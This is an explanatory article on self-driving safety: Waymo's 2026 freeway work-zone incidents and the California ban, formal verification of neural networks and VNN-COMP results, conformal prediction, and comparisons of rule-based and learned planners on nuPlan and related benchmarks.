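It is risky to guess which part of a self-driving system failed. In one of the later incidents, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker, who wrongly answered "No", according to the NTSB. The car then drove past the bus, and anyone who saw only a video of that might have blamed its perception network.

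NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes one event, on April 20, 2026, in which an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road but only slowed down. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

### Freeway work zones and the California ban

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, in which they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, to failing to recognise the work zone, or to both. The remedy changed recognition, priorities and speed together, and Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures, so the remedy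 does not show which problem caused the events.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they reach the same closure, whereas human drivers make mistakes largely independently. An unfamiliar layout can therefore cause several dangerous events before anyone has time to react.

Waymo stopped its freeway service after the May events, began installing the remedy on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. According to Rivers, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, describes two incidents that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited. On November 5, three cars drove into a work zone. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that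 were deliberately slowing traffic.

On November 11, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in every other market, but continued testing there with trained people behind the wheel.

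Waymo points out that none of the recent incidents in work zones caused a collision or an injury, but they still show that the June remedy was incomplete. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the remedy helped, because outsiders can't compare incidents per freeway mile before and after it. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that Waymo expanded its service area in California in August, so its cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn than in the spring.

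### Would more data and larger models help?

Many developers reply that these failures become rarer as networks grow and train on more driving. The best direct evidence is Waymo's own study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), in which researchers trained models of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving. Performance improved with more computation, following a power law. Greater accuracy on recordings does not guarantee better closed-loop driving, but in this study the two improved together. Waymo's falling crash rate, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), also fits the developers' view.

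Under a power law, each further improvement takes more computation than the last. If ten times as much computation cut the error by a quarter, halving the error would take about 260 times as much, and halving it again would take 260 times that amount. These figures are invented, but any power law follows the same pattern.

Results from robots are mixed on whether more training data helps them cope with change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that π0.5, a model trained on a broad mixture of robot data, scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The two models also differ in design, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that broader data helps. The paper's own model struggled when objects were in new places, and its researchers expect larger and more varied datasets to reduce that problem. But *ΔWAM* scored 2.1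 points higher than π0.5 without the large-scale robot training that several of its competitors had. How engineers connect what a model sees to how it moves may therefore matter as much as the amount of data, at least for changes in geometry.

New data also contains events in proportion to how often they happen. A fleet that doubles its recordings will have about twice as many examples of rain, but perhaps only its second example of an officer hidden by a lorry. Once engineers know about such a case, they can collect or simulate more examples of it. This resembles adding an exception to a list of rules, but a network may also apply the new examples to similar situations that nobody listed, though only further tests can show whether it does.

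## How much can be proved about a neural network?

Further tests lengthen the list of inputs that engineers have tried, but the list is always finite. A trained network is also a fixed piece of arithmetic, so engineers can sometimes prove how it behaves on infinitely many inputs at once. They choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*, and ask whether

*f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X*

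where *f* is the network. For a small network that controls a car's brakes, *X* might be every speed between 10 and 20 metres per second combined with every gap under 10 metres, and *Y* every brake command above half strength. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, which here is an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. If it finds one, it has refuted the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Often it runs out of time first.

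### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and one output:

*y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*

ReLU is the usual name for the step *max(0, …)*, which replaces a negative number with zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is bound propagation, in which the verifier works out the lowest and highest value each unit can take and passes these limits forward through the network. The difference *x₁ − x₂* lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too weak to prove the property, even though *y* equals the distance between *x₁* and *x₂* and so never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units separately and misses that they cannot both be positive, since each input would have to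 be larger than the other.

Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If *x₁* is at least as large as *x₂*, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x₂* is larger, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Any unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need a split like this, and each split can double the number of cases. Ten such units can produce 1,024 cases, and 20 more than a million. In the example, one split settled both units, and much of the skill in building a verifier lies in finding such splits.

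Better bounds also save splits. Instead of passing on two numbers, a verifier can pass on a straight line that is never below the ReLU. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2, which gives

*y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1*

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. The line is not exact, though, because at *z* = 0 it gives 0.5 where the ReLU gives 0. Over many layers, such gaps accumulate until the verifier has to split the problem into cases, each with narrower ranges and tighter lines. The verifier discards the cases it can prove and splits the others again, a procedure called branch and bound.

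### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the airliner system whose table researchers had checked against a theorem. For a prototype, researchers compressed its lookup tables into 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs that describe the encounter with the other aircraft and produces a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A requirement might be that a network never reports "clear of conflict" while an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

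In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check properties of these networks. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that standard solvers handle a network's weighted sums easily, but the either-or choice in each ReLU makes the search grow exponentially. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex therefore solves the weighted sums first and handles a ReLU only when necessary, which often lets it safely ignore many of them. Reluplex could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

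The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, making 186 questions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139, so splitting matters even for networks this small.

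A counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter in which the network breaks the requirement, so they can judge whether the encounter could occur and whether the advisory would be dangerous. Each of the 139 proofs concerns only the scores at one moment. None shows that two aircraft will stay apart, which would also require a model of how they fly.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but that total overstates the field's strength because nearly a third of the questions concern sentence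 classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the more informative benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
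| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers are cut-down versions of a design that many current models use. They have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The questions allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness, yet the best tools with confirmed results left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result needs checking because the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably go undetected. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

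No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. These networks reduce many of their internal numbers to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and the best of them reads 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark takes nine images and allows each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. For 36 of the 45 combinations, the tools found a counterexample, meaning an altered image that the network misreads. Nine images are a small sample, but an engineer who knew only the 96% figure would not have expected so many counterexamples.

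Verifiers are improving. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 questions in 2025 and 160 in 2026, though the two sets of images may differ. These results don't show how many properties of an ordinary network can be proved, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy questions. The competition has nothing close to a complete driving system. Its nearest equivalent is a simplified object detector that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, which have about one 770th as many pixels as a high-definition image. For 66 of 72 questions, α,β-CROWN proved that the detector would still find the object after small changes to the image.

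### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

VGG16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. One reason is that difficulty depends on how many units can switch between on and off within *X*. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change. Most units then probably stay on, or stay off, for every permitted image, so the verifier doesn't have to split them.

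The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. Halving every input range splits a problem with five inputs into 32 smaller ones, but it would split a problem with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image into 2³⁰⁷². Another benchmark includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the leading tools settled 20 of its 21 questions. The kind of arithmetic matters too. A transformer multiplies together numbers that both depend on the image, and straight lines approximate such products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

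Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can switch on or off. The strongest tools still settled all 120 questions in the ReluSplitter benchmark, while SuperSimple settled 52.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove that small changes won't alter the label. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled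 only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A network that mislabels four in ten images would be useless in a car, even if its labels were proved stable.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it can be wrong. One of the 2026 benchmarks includes hard-to-find counterexamples to catch tools that claim false proofs. Even α,β-CROWN lost points there for one answer. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was written mostly by an AI coding assistant, which its two developers used for about two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, which is encouraging but does not prove it correct. They hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

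Rounding causes a subtler problem, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. In 2026 the organisers therefore accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but did not count a contrary proof as wrong. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one in front, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one question must have received both answers. Engineers can usually avoid this by proving a slightly stricter property than they need, such as a gap of 10.1 metres when 10 is enough.

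### One step of brightness around one image

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same label to every image sufficiently close to a chosen one. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may rise or fall by one step of brightness, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ such images. A proof covers all of them, which testing could not do, but a person could not tell them apart.

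Changes on a road are much larger. When the child beside the parked van moves, the pixels along her outline change from the colour of the van to the colour of her coat, perhaps by 100 steps of brightness. A proof for changes of one brightness step does not cover the camera's next image of her, let alone an image of another child. Allowing changes of 100 steps would not help, because the set *X* would then include images in which she has faded into the van, and no network should have to label those "pedestrian".

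A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the network labels the chosen image correctly. If the network misses a child in that image, a verifier might prove that it misses her in all the nearby images too. Engineers can start from images that the network labels correctly, but they can't extend the property to every image of a pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

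Researchers have tried to make the permitted changes more realistic. One benchmark calculates how an indoor scene would look if a robot's camera moved or turned slightly, and the leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving car.

These proofs are still useful against sensor noise and an attacker who can make only small changes. But a car's safety also depends on how it uses the labels. A car that keeps signs in memory can tolerate one wrong label, and a car that labels a child correctly in 30 successive images may still brake too late. Engineers have to include the controller and the vehicle in the model to get evidence about safety.

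### Putting measured errors in place of the network

Verification tools can fully prove safety when the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as position and speed. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the networks classify which states of a machine are safe. The verifier has to show that every state the network marks as safe obeys the safety limits, and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together these conditions form an invariant, like the one behind the safe following distance in RSS, so they cover a run of any length. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The tasks have only two to six quantities each, and the results depend on the accuracy of the equations of motion.

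This direct approach does not work with a camera, because nobody has an equation for the image it will record at a given place on a given day. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for one when they analysed TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. The researchers divided the true values into a limited number of classes, ran the network on 11,108 test images, and counted how often it mistook each class for each of the others. In their model, they then replaced the network with these error rates. Software can analyse the resulting model, which combines the controller, a description of the aircraft's motion and the table of error probabilities.

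In a small invented example, the aircraft can be at the centre of the taxiway, to one side, or off it. When the aircraft is at the centre, the network is right 98% of the time, and in the other 2% the controller steers the aircraft to one side. When the aircraft is to one side, the network is right 95% of the time, and the controller steers it back to the centre. The network wrongly outputs "centre" 4% of the time, and the aircraft stays where it is. In the remaining 1%, it outputs the wrong side, and the controller steers the aircraft off the taxiway. Over 100 steps, the chance of leaving the taxiway is about 2%.

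Engineers can also use the calculation to see which errors contribute most to the risk, which they could not learn from test accuracy alone. Halving the 1% error would halve the risk, and so would halving the errors at the centre. Halving the 4% error would make almost no difference, although it is the most common of the three.

The method works for a network of any size because the researchers only need to run the network, but it proves nothing about the network itself. The result holds only if the error rates on the taxiway match those in the test, and the table may omit rare errors. If only 50 test images show the aircraft near the edge, a mistake that happens once in 200 such images will probably not appear.

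The table also leaves out how long errors last. Suppose 90% of images are bright, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are dark, with an error rate of 21%, which makes the average error rate 3%. Suppose also that two errors in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the model draws the lighting afresh for every image, the chance of errors in any given pair of consecutive images is 0.09%. If the lighting instead stays the same for the whole journey, as it would on a dark evening, the average chance is about 0.45%, five times as high, and the chance on a dark evening is 4.4%.

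*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this by dividing the TaxiNet data into bright and dark images and building a separate table for each. The study also applies the approach to a simulated model racing car. Errors can still persist from one image to the next when their cause has no separate table, such as a skid mark that resembles the centre line. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore includes a check that a guarantee built from sample runs still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

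Researchers can also train a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and a few numbers that represent other variation. A verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network with very few inputs. Several tools settled all 60 questions in a taxiing benchmark of this kind. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they do not cover snow if the generator never learned to draw it.

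### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to put a margin around each output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers take 99 labelled images not used in training, known as the calibration set, and sort the network's errors on them by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, they report every later estimate as accurate to within 0.8 metres. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error.

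In general, with *n* calibration examples and a permitted failure rate *α*, the margin is the error with rank

*(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up*

The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well for 13,000 parameters or 13 billion. Two of the VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, offer a version of it for networks and inputs too large for their exact methods. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee applies to an input drawn at random in the same way as the calibration examples, not to the worst input in *X* or one chosen by an attacker.

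Like an average error rate, this guarantee can hold even when the network is nearly always wrong about one group, such as children. At ten images a second, a failure rate of 10% means about one failure a second. For a rate of one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration examples.

The guarantee also depends on future images resembling the calibration set. After a distribution shift, the formula still gives 0.8 metres, however large the true errors become, until engineers recalibrate with images from the new conditions.

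## Which drives better when both face the same test?

A proof or an error margin covers one component under stated conditions. To compare whole planners, researchers let each one drive the same simulated car through the same traffic and score the result. Planners built mainly from hand-written rules have won many of these comparisons since 2023. But rule-based and learned planners both did badly in unusual situations, and some rankings changed when researchers changed the simulator.

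### nuPlan and the planner that won

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, the benchmark behind most of these comparisons. It contains 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each test starts from a moment in one of the recordings. The planner receives a map and a list of surrounding objects, and outputs a path. A standard controller follows that path, so the car can end up somewhere the human driver never went. In the simpler version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, the other vehicles respond to what is ahead of them, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

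The score for a test has two parts, which nuPlan multiplies together:

*score = (no collision × on the road × right direction × some progress) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16*

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A car that leaves the road scores zero, however comfortable the ride. A car that is perfect except for making only 80% of the expected progress scores 15/16, or 0.94. Most later studies multiply the result by 100.

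One of the simplest planners in the benchmark uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that physicists published in 2000 to describe cars following one another. In its usual form, the car's acceleration is

*A × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]*

where *A* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the speed, *v₀* the desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *d* the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. At half its desired speed and twice its desired gap, the car accelerates at 69% of the maximum. The planner simply steers along the middle of the lane.

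Karnchanachari and colleagues compared this planner, IDM, with UrbanDriver, a network trained to imitate human drivers. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 for matching the recorded drives, and IDM scored 0.30. When the planners controlled the car in traffic that reacted to it, UrbanDriver's small errors could build up, and it scored 0.67 to IDM's 0.76.

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues published in 2023, extends IDM by choosing among 15 candidate motions at every step, as *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) explains. The candidates follow the middle of the lane or a line slightly to one side, at different target speeds, and IDM controls the distance to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed simulates each candidate a short way into the future, scores it with a formula very similar to nuPlan's own, and carries out the best one.

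Suppose a parked van sticks out a little into the lane. A candidate that stays in the middle hits the van and scores 0. Under nuPlan's formula, a slower candidate that moves a metre to the left might get 0.6 for progress and full marks for everything else, which gives it a score of 0.88. One that stops behind the van might get only 0.3 for progress and score 0.78, so the planner moves left. If the van blocks the whole lane, every candidate that keeps going hits it, so the planner stops and waits.

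The winning entry in nuPlan's 2023 competition was mostly this rule-based method. It used a neural network only to correct the later part of the planned path. It scored 0.895 overall, and the runner-up, which refined a learned plan with an optimiser, scored 0.875. The next two entries also combined learning with other methods, so no purely learned planner reached the top four.

Learned planners have since almost caught up in ordinary driving. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists published scores for a standard set of nuPlan tests. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 92.1 out of 100, and CaRL, a network trained by reinforcement learning, scores 90.6.

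### Eighty rare situations

PDM-Closed scored 92 although it cannot change lanes, which suggests that the standard tests are too easy. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) searched these tests for hard cases and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of them had faults in the simulation, such as the car starting off the road. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved more dangerously than real traffic would.

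The researchers therefore built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by adding obstacles, people and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked vehicles the car can edge past, parked vehicles it must overtake in the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving. The table shows the six best planners in the main comparison.

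| Planner | Type | Ordinary driving | interPlan | Edging past a parked vehicle | Jaywalkers | Accident sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 | 74 | 48 | 0 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| IDM with lane changes | rules | 75 | 31 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 | 10 | 44 | 18 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 | 36 | 56 | 0 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

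At the accident sites, a planner must infer that the crashed cars will not move and then drive around them. PDM-Closed stopped behind them as if they were ordinary traffic. DTPP was the only planner to score anything there. It combines a learned cost function with a sampler that generates candidate motions.

PDM-Closed's score of 42 overstates how well it drives. It scored 62 in the lane-change tests without ever reaching the required lane, because a car that stays safely in the wrong lane still gets points for comfort, speed and keeping its distance. IDM with a lane-change rule reached the required lane in 52% of these tests, but it also had collisions. With jaywalkers, PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM because it looked only two seconds ahead. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within that horizon.

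PDM-Closed failed where its designers had not given it a suitable manoeuvre, which supports the usual criticism of rules. The learned planners faced the same surprises and did worse, so these results do not support the usual claim that learning copes better with the unexpected.

Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose between five behaviours, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, while PDM-Closed worked out the exact motion. The best version scored 53, compared with a best score of 22 when language models planned the path directly. The combination still got stuck behind some obstacles because the language model kept switching between overtaking and waiting.

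### Adding the missing manoeuvres

If PDM-Closed failed mainly because it could not change lanes, engineers should be able to fix much of the problem by hand. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with a rule-based planner called RAD. PDM-Closed chooses its possible paths once, at the start of a test, whereas RAD searches the map again at every step and adds neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. RAD also favours motions that end closer to the destination. When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving in the wrong direction.

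RAD scored 72 on interPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed, and also did slightly better in ordinary driving. Adding LAD, a learned planner built on a small language model, raised the interPlan score to 74. Much of interPlan's difficulty therefore came from a few missing manoeuvres, which engineers could add without any deeper understanding of traffic.

However, RAD's designers knew which situations interPlan contains, while PDM-Closed's designers did not. As the qualification problem implies, a car on the road will meet situations that nobody has listed, and an improvement from 42 to 72 on known types is weak evidence of how RAD would handle those. RAD is also not purely hand-written, because its candidates include typical motions that a program extracted from recordings of human drivers.

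### Work zones from dashcam videos

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) builds a driving test from real work zones, reconstructing dashcam videos from 17 American cities as three-dimensional scenes in which a simulated car can drive. To check each scene, the researchers replayed the human driver's path in it and scored the result. The driver had got through without an accident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed.

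The planners had learned from or been designed for nuPlan, and none had trained on the new scenes. When the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, the three purely learned planners scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7, and PDM-Closed scored 53.0. A hybrid version of Pluto scored highest, at 57.5. It adds a rule-based safety mechanism to a learned planner that scored 32.7 without it. Diffusion Planner, which scored 24.0, had collisions in 52% of scenes, compared with 2% for PDM-Closed.

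All five planners struggled to make the lane changes that the cones required. Removing the moving traffic raised PDM-Closed's score only to 56.4, so the work zone's layout was the main difficulty. The study did not test RAD, whose lane changes might have helped.

The researchers' check may also have removed some of the hardest scenes. nuPlan's scoring can penalize a driver for correctly braking hard or following cones into an oncoming lane, which makes the scene look like a faulty reconstruction.

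### Sixteen textbook planners and one perception network

All the tests so far give the planner an accurate list of objects. Look tested whether hand-written planners still work with the less reliable output of a perception network. The study replaced only the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023.

The sixteen replacements combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the car's motion along or near it. The most successful path method, hybrid A\*, searches over positions and headings for a route whose curves the car can drive. It treats most stationary vehicles as obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with UniAD's forecast of where other vehicles will be.

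The planners drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars. The driving score, from 0 to 100, combines route completion with safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven lower. The best combination raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. Look had tuned it on other data and did not adjust it for HUGSIM.

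In one scenario, a car stands 20 metres ahead. UniAD detects it, but its planner drives into it after four seconds. The textbook planner uses the same detection and passes on the left. The average gain was 18.8 points across the scenarios with standing cars and 17.8 across those with oncoming cars. There was no gain against cars that steer towards the simulated car, because UniAD did not predict that they would turn.

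The textbook planner started more slowly, but caution does not explain most of its advantage. It led by 14.6 points in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, and by only 4.0 points where it was much slower.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD's planner must have been at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the test cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault.

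Some newer learned systems score higher than the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. It led on the easy and medium scenarios, while the textbook planner led on the hard ones, 34.8 to 30.6. WA-JEPA does its own perception, so its overall lead does not prove that its planning is better. A textbook planner using WA-JEPA's perception might score even higher, or it might lose useful information. Published scores for other learned systems reach 54.7, but those tests used different simulator versions or scenarios.

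### How a test can favour one side

In nuPlan's reactive tests, the simulated traffic follows IDM, the same model that PDM-Closed uses to control its speed. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. The simulated vehicles keep to the middle of their lane and react to the vehicle in front, so they rarely do anything that PDM-Closed is not designed for. According to Hallgarten and colleagues, the simulated vehicles ignore those in the next lane even where two lanes are about to merge.

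In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced this traffic with vehicles controlled by a network trained on recordings. They compared planners on a random set of scenarios and a hard set.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
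| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored well above a replay of the human driver's recorded driving. PDM-Closed is unlikely to drive better than the human, so the replay probably scored low because the simulated traffic did not behave like the traffic around the real car. Learned traffic removed most of this anomaly and reversed the ranking on the hard scenarios, but PDM-Closed still led the learned planners on the random ones.

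The new test may instead be biased towards learned planners. Its simulated traffic and the learned planners were both trained on human driving, which may make the traffic easier for those planners to predict. The hard scenarios also come from a set that other researchers chose partly because PDM-Closed did badly in them. The reversal is good evidence that the old traffic favoured rule-based planners, but not that learned planners are better in difficult situations.

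Scoring can also bias the comparison, because PDM-Closed chooses its motions with a near copy of nuPlan's scoring formula, while a network that imitates people does not. This probably explains only a small part of PDM-Closed's success, because one of Look's textbook planners uses its own cost function and still scored 90.4 in ordinary reactive driving, less than two points behind PDM-Closed.

Some scores favour learned planners by rewarding similarity to the recorded human drive, although a car that passes an obstacle on the left may be driving well even if the human passed it on the right. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, measured this effect with a planner that follows a ranked list of driving rules. The planner scored on average 0.04 percentage points below a replay of the human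 drive on 16 safety and traffic rules that do not refer to the recording, but 10.1 points below it on two rules that do.

The work-zone test has a similar feature, because it restricts the car to the lanes along the human driver's route. Allowing all lanes raised the hybrid's score from 57.5 to 68.8 and the best learned planner's from 32.7 to 43.0, but did not change the planners' ranking.

HUGSIM, by contrast, does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that tends to go round obstacles. The planner that did best there scored only 84.0 in ordinary nuPlan driving, which does penalise it. The controller that turns a path into motion can also affect the score. Ghosh and colleagues raised LAD's nuPlan score from 78.4 to 82.5 by using a better controller, without changing the planner.

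Accurate object lists protect both kinds of planner from perception errors. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added random errors to the size and position of objects, UrbanDriver's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. That is mildly reassuring, but leaving a child off the list is a much more serious error than misplacing the child by half a metre. Accurate lists also hide failures to recognise a work zone, because they give the planner the position of every cone. Waymo gave this kind of failure as one possible cause of its freeway incidents.

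### The case for learning the whole task

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, argued in 2025 and 2026 that a car should learn the whole task of turning sensor data into motion. They argued partly that hand-written interfaces between perception and planning lose information. For example, if the detector reports no pedestrian, the planner receives nothing about the shoes visible beneath a parked van. Engineers can add an entry for shoes, but they would also need entries for a driver waving someone across, a ball rolling out between parked cars, and other such cases.

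The companies also argue that rules do not scale, because each new entry needs rules that interact with the existing ones. Developers can keep improving a network, they argue, by making it larger and training it on more data. Karnchanachari and colleagues give this view some support in the case of planning, noting that a cost function that produces human-like driving is hard to write and that developers spend enormous effort on tuning.

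nuPlan, interPlan and the work-zone tests cannot check whether interfaces lose important information, because they give every planner the same objects and map. Details such as the shoes are missing before any planner starts. HUGSIM can check part of the claim, since it supplies camera images. UniAD's planner can use the internal features of its perception modules, while the textbook planners receive only their final outputs. The best textbook planner nevertheless drove better, so access to more information does not guarantee better decisions. This is weak evidence against much larger systems, because UniAD learned from nuScenes, a dataset with only about five hours of driving.

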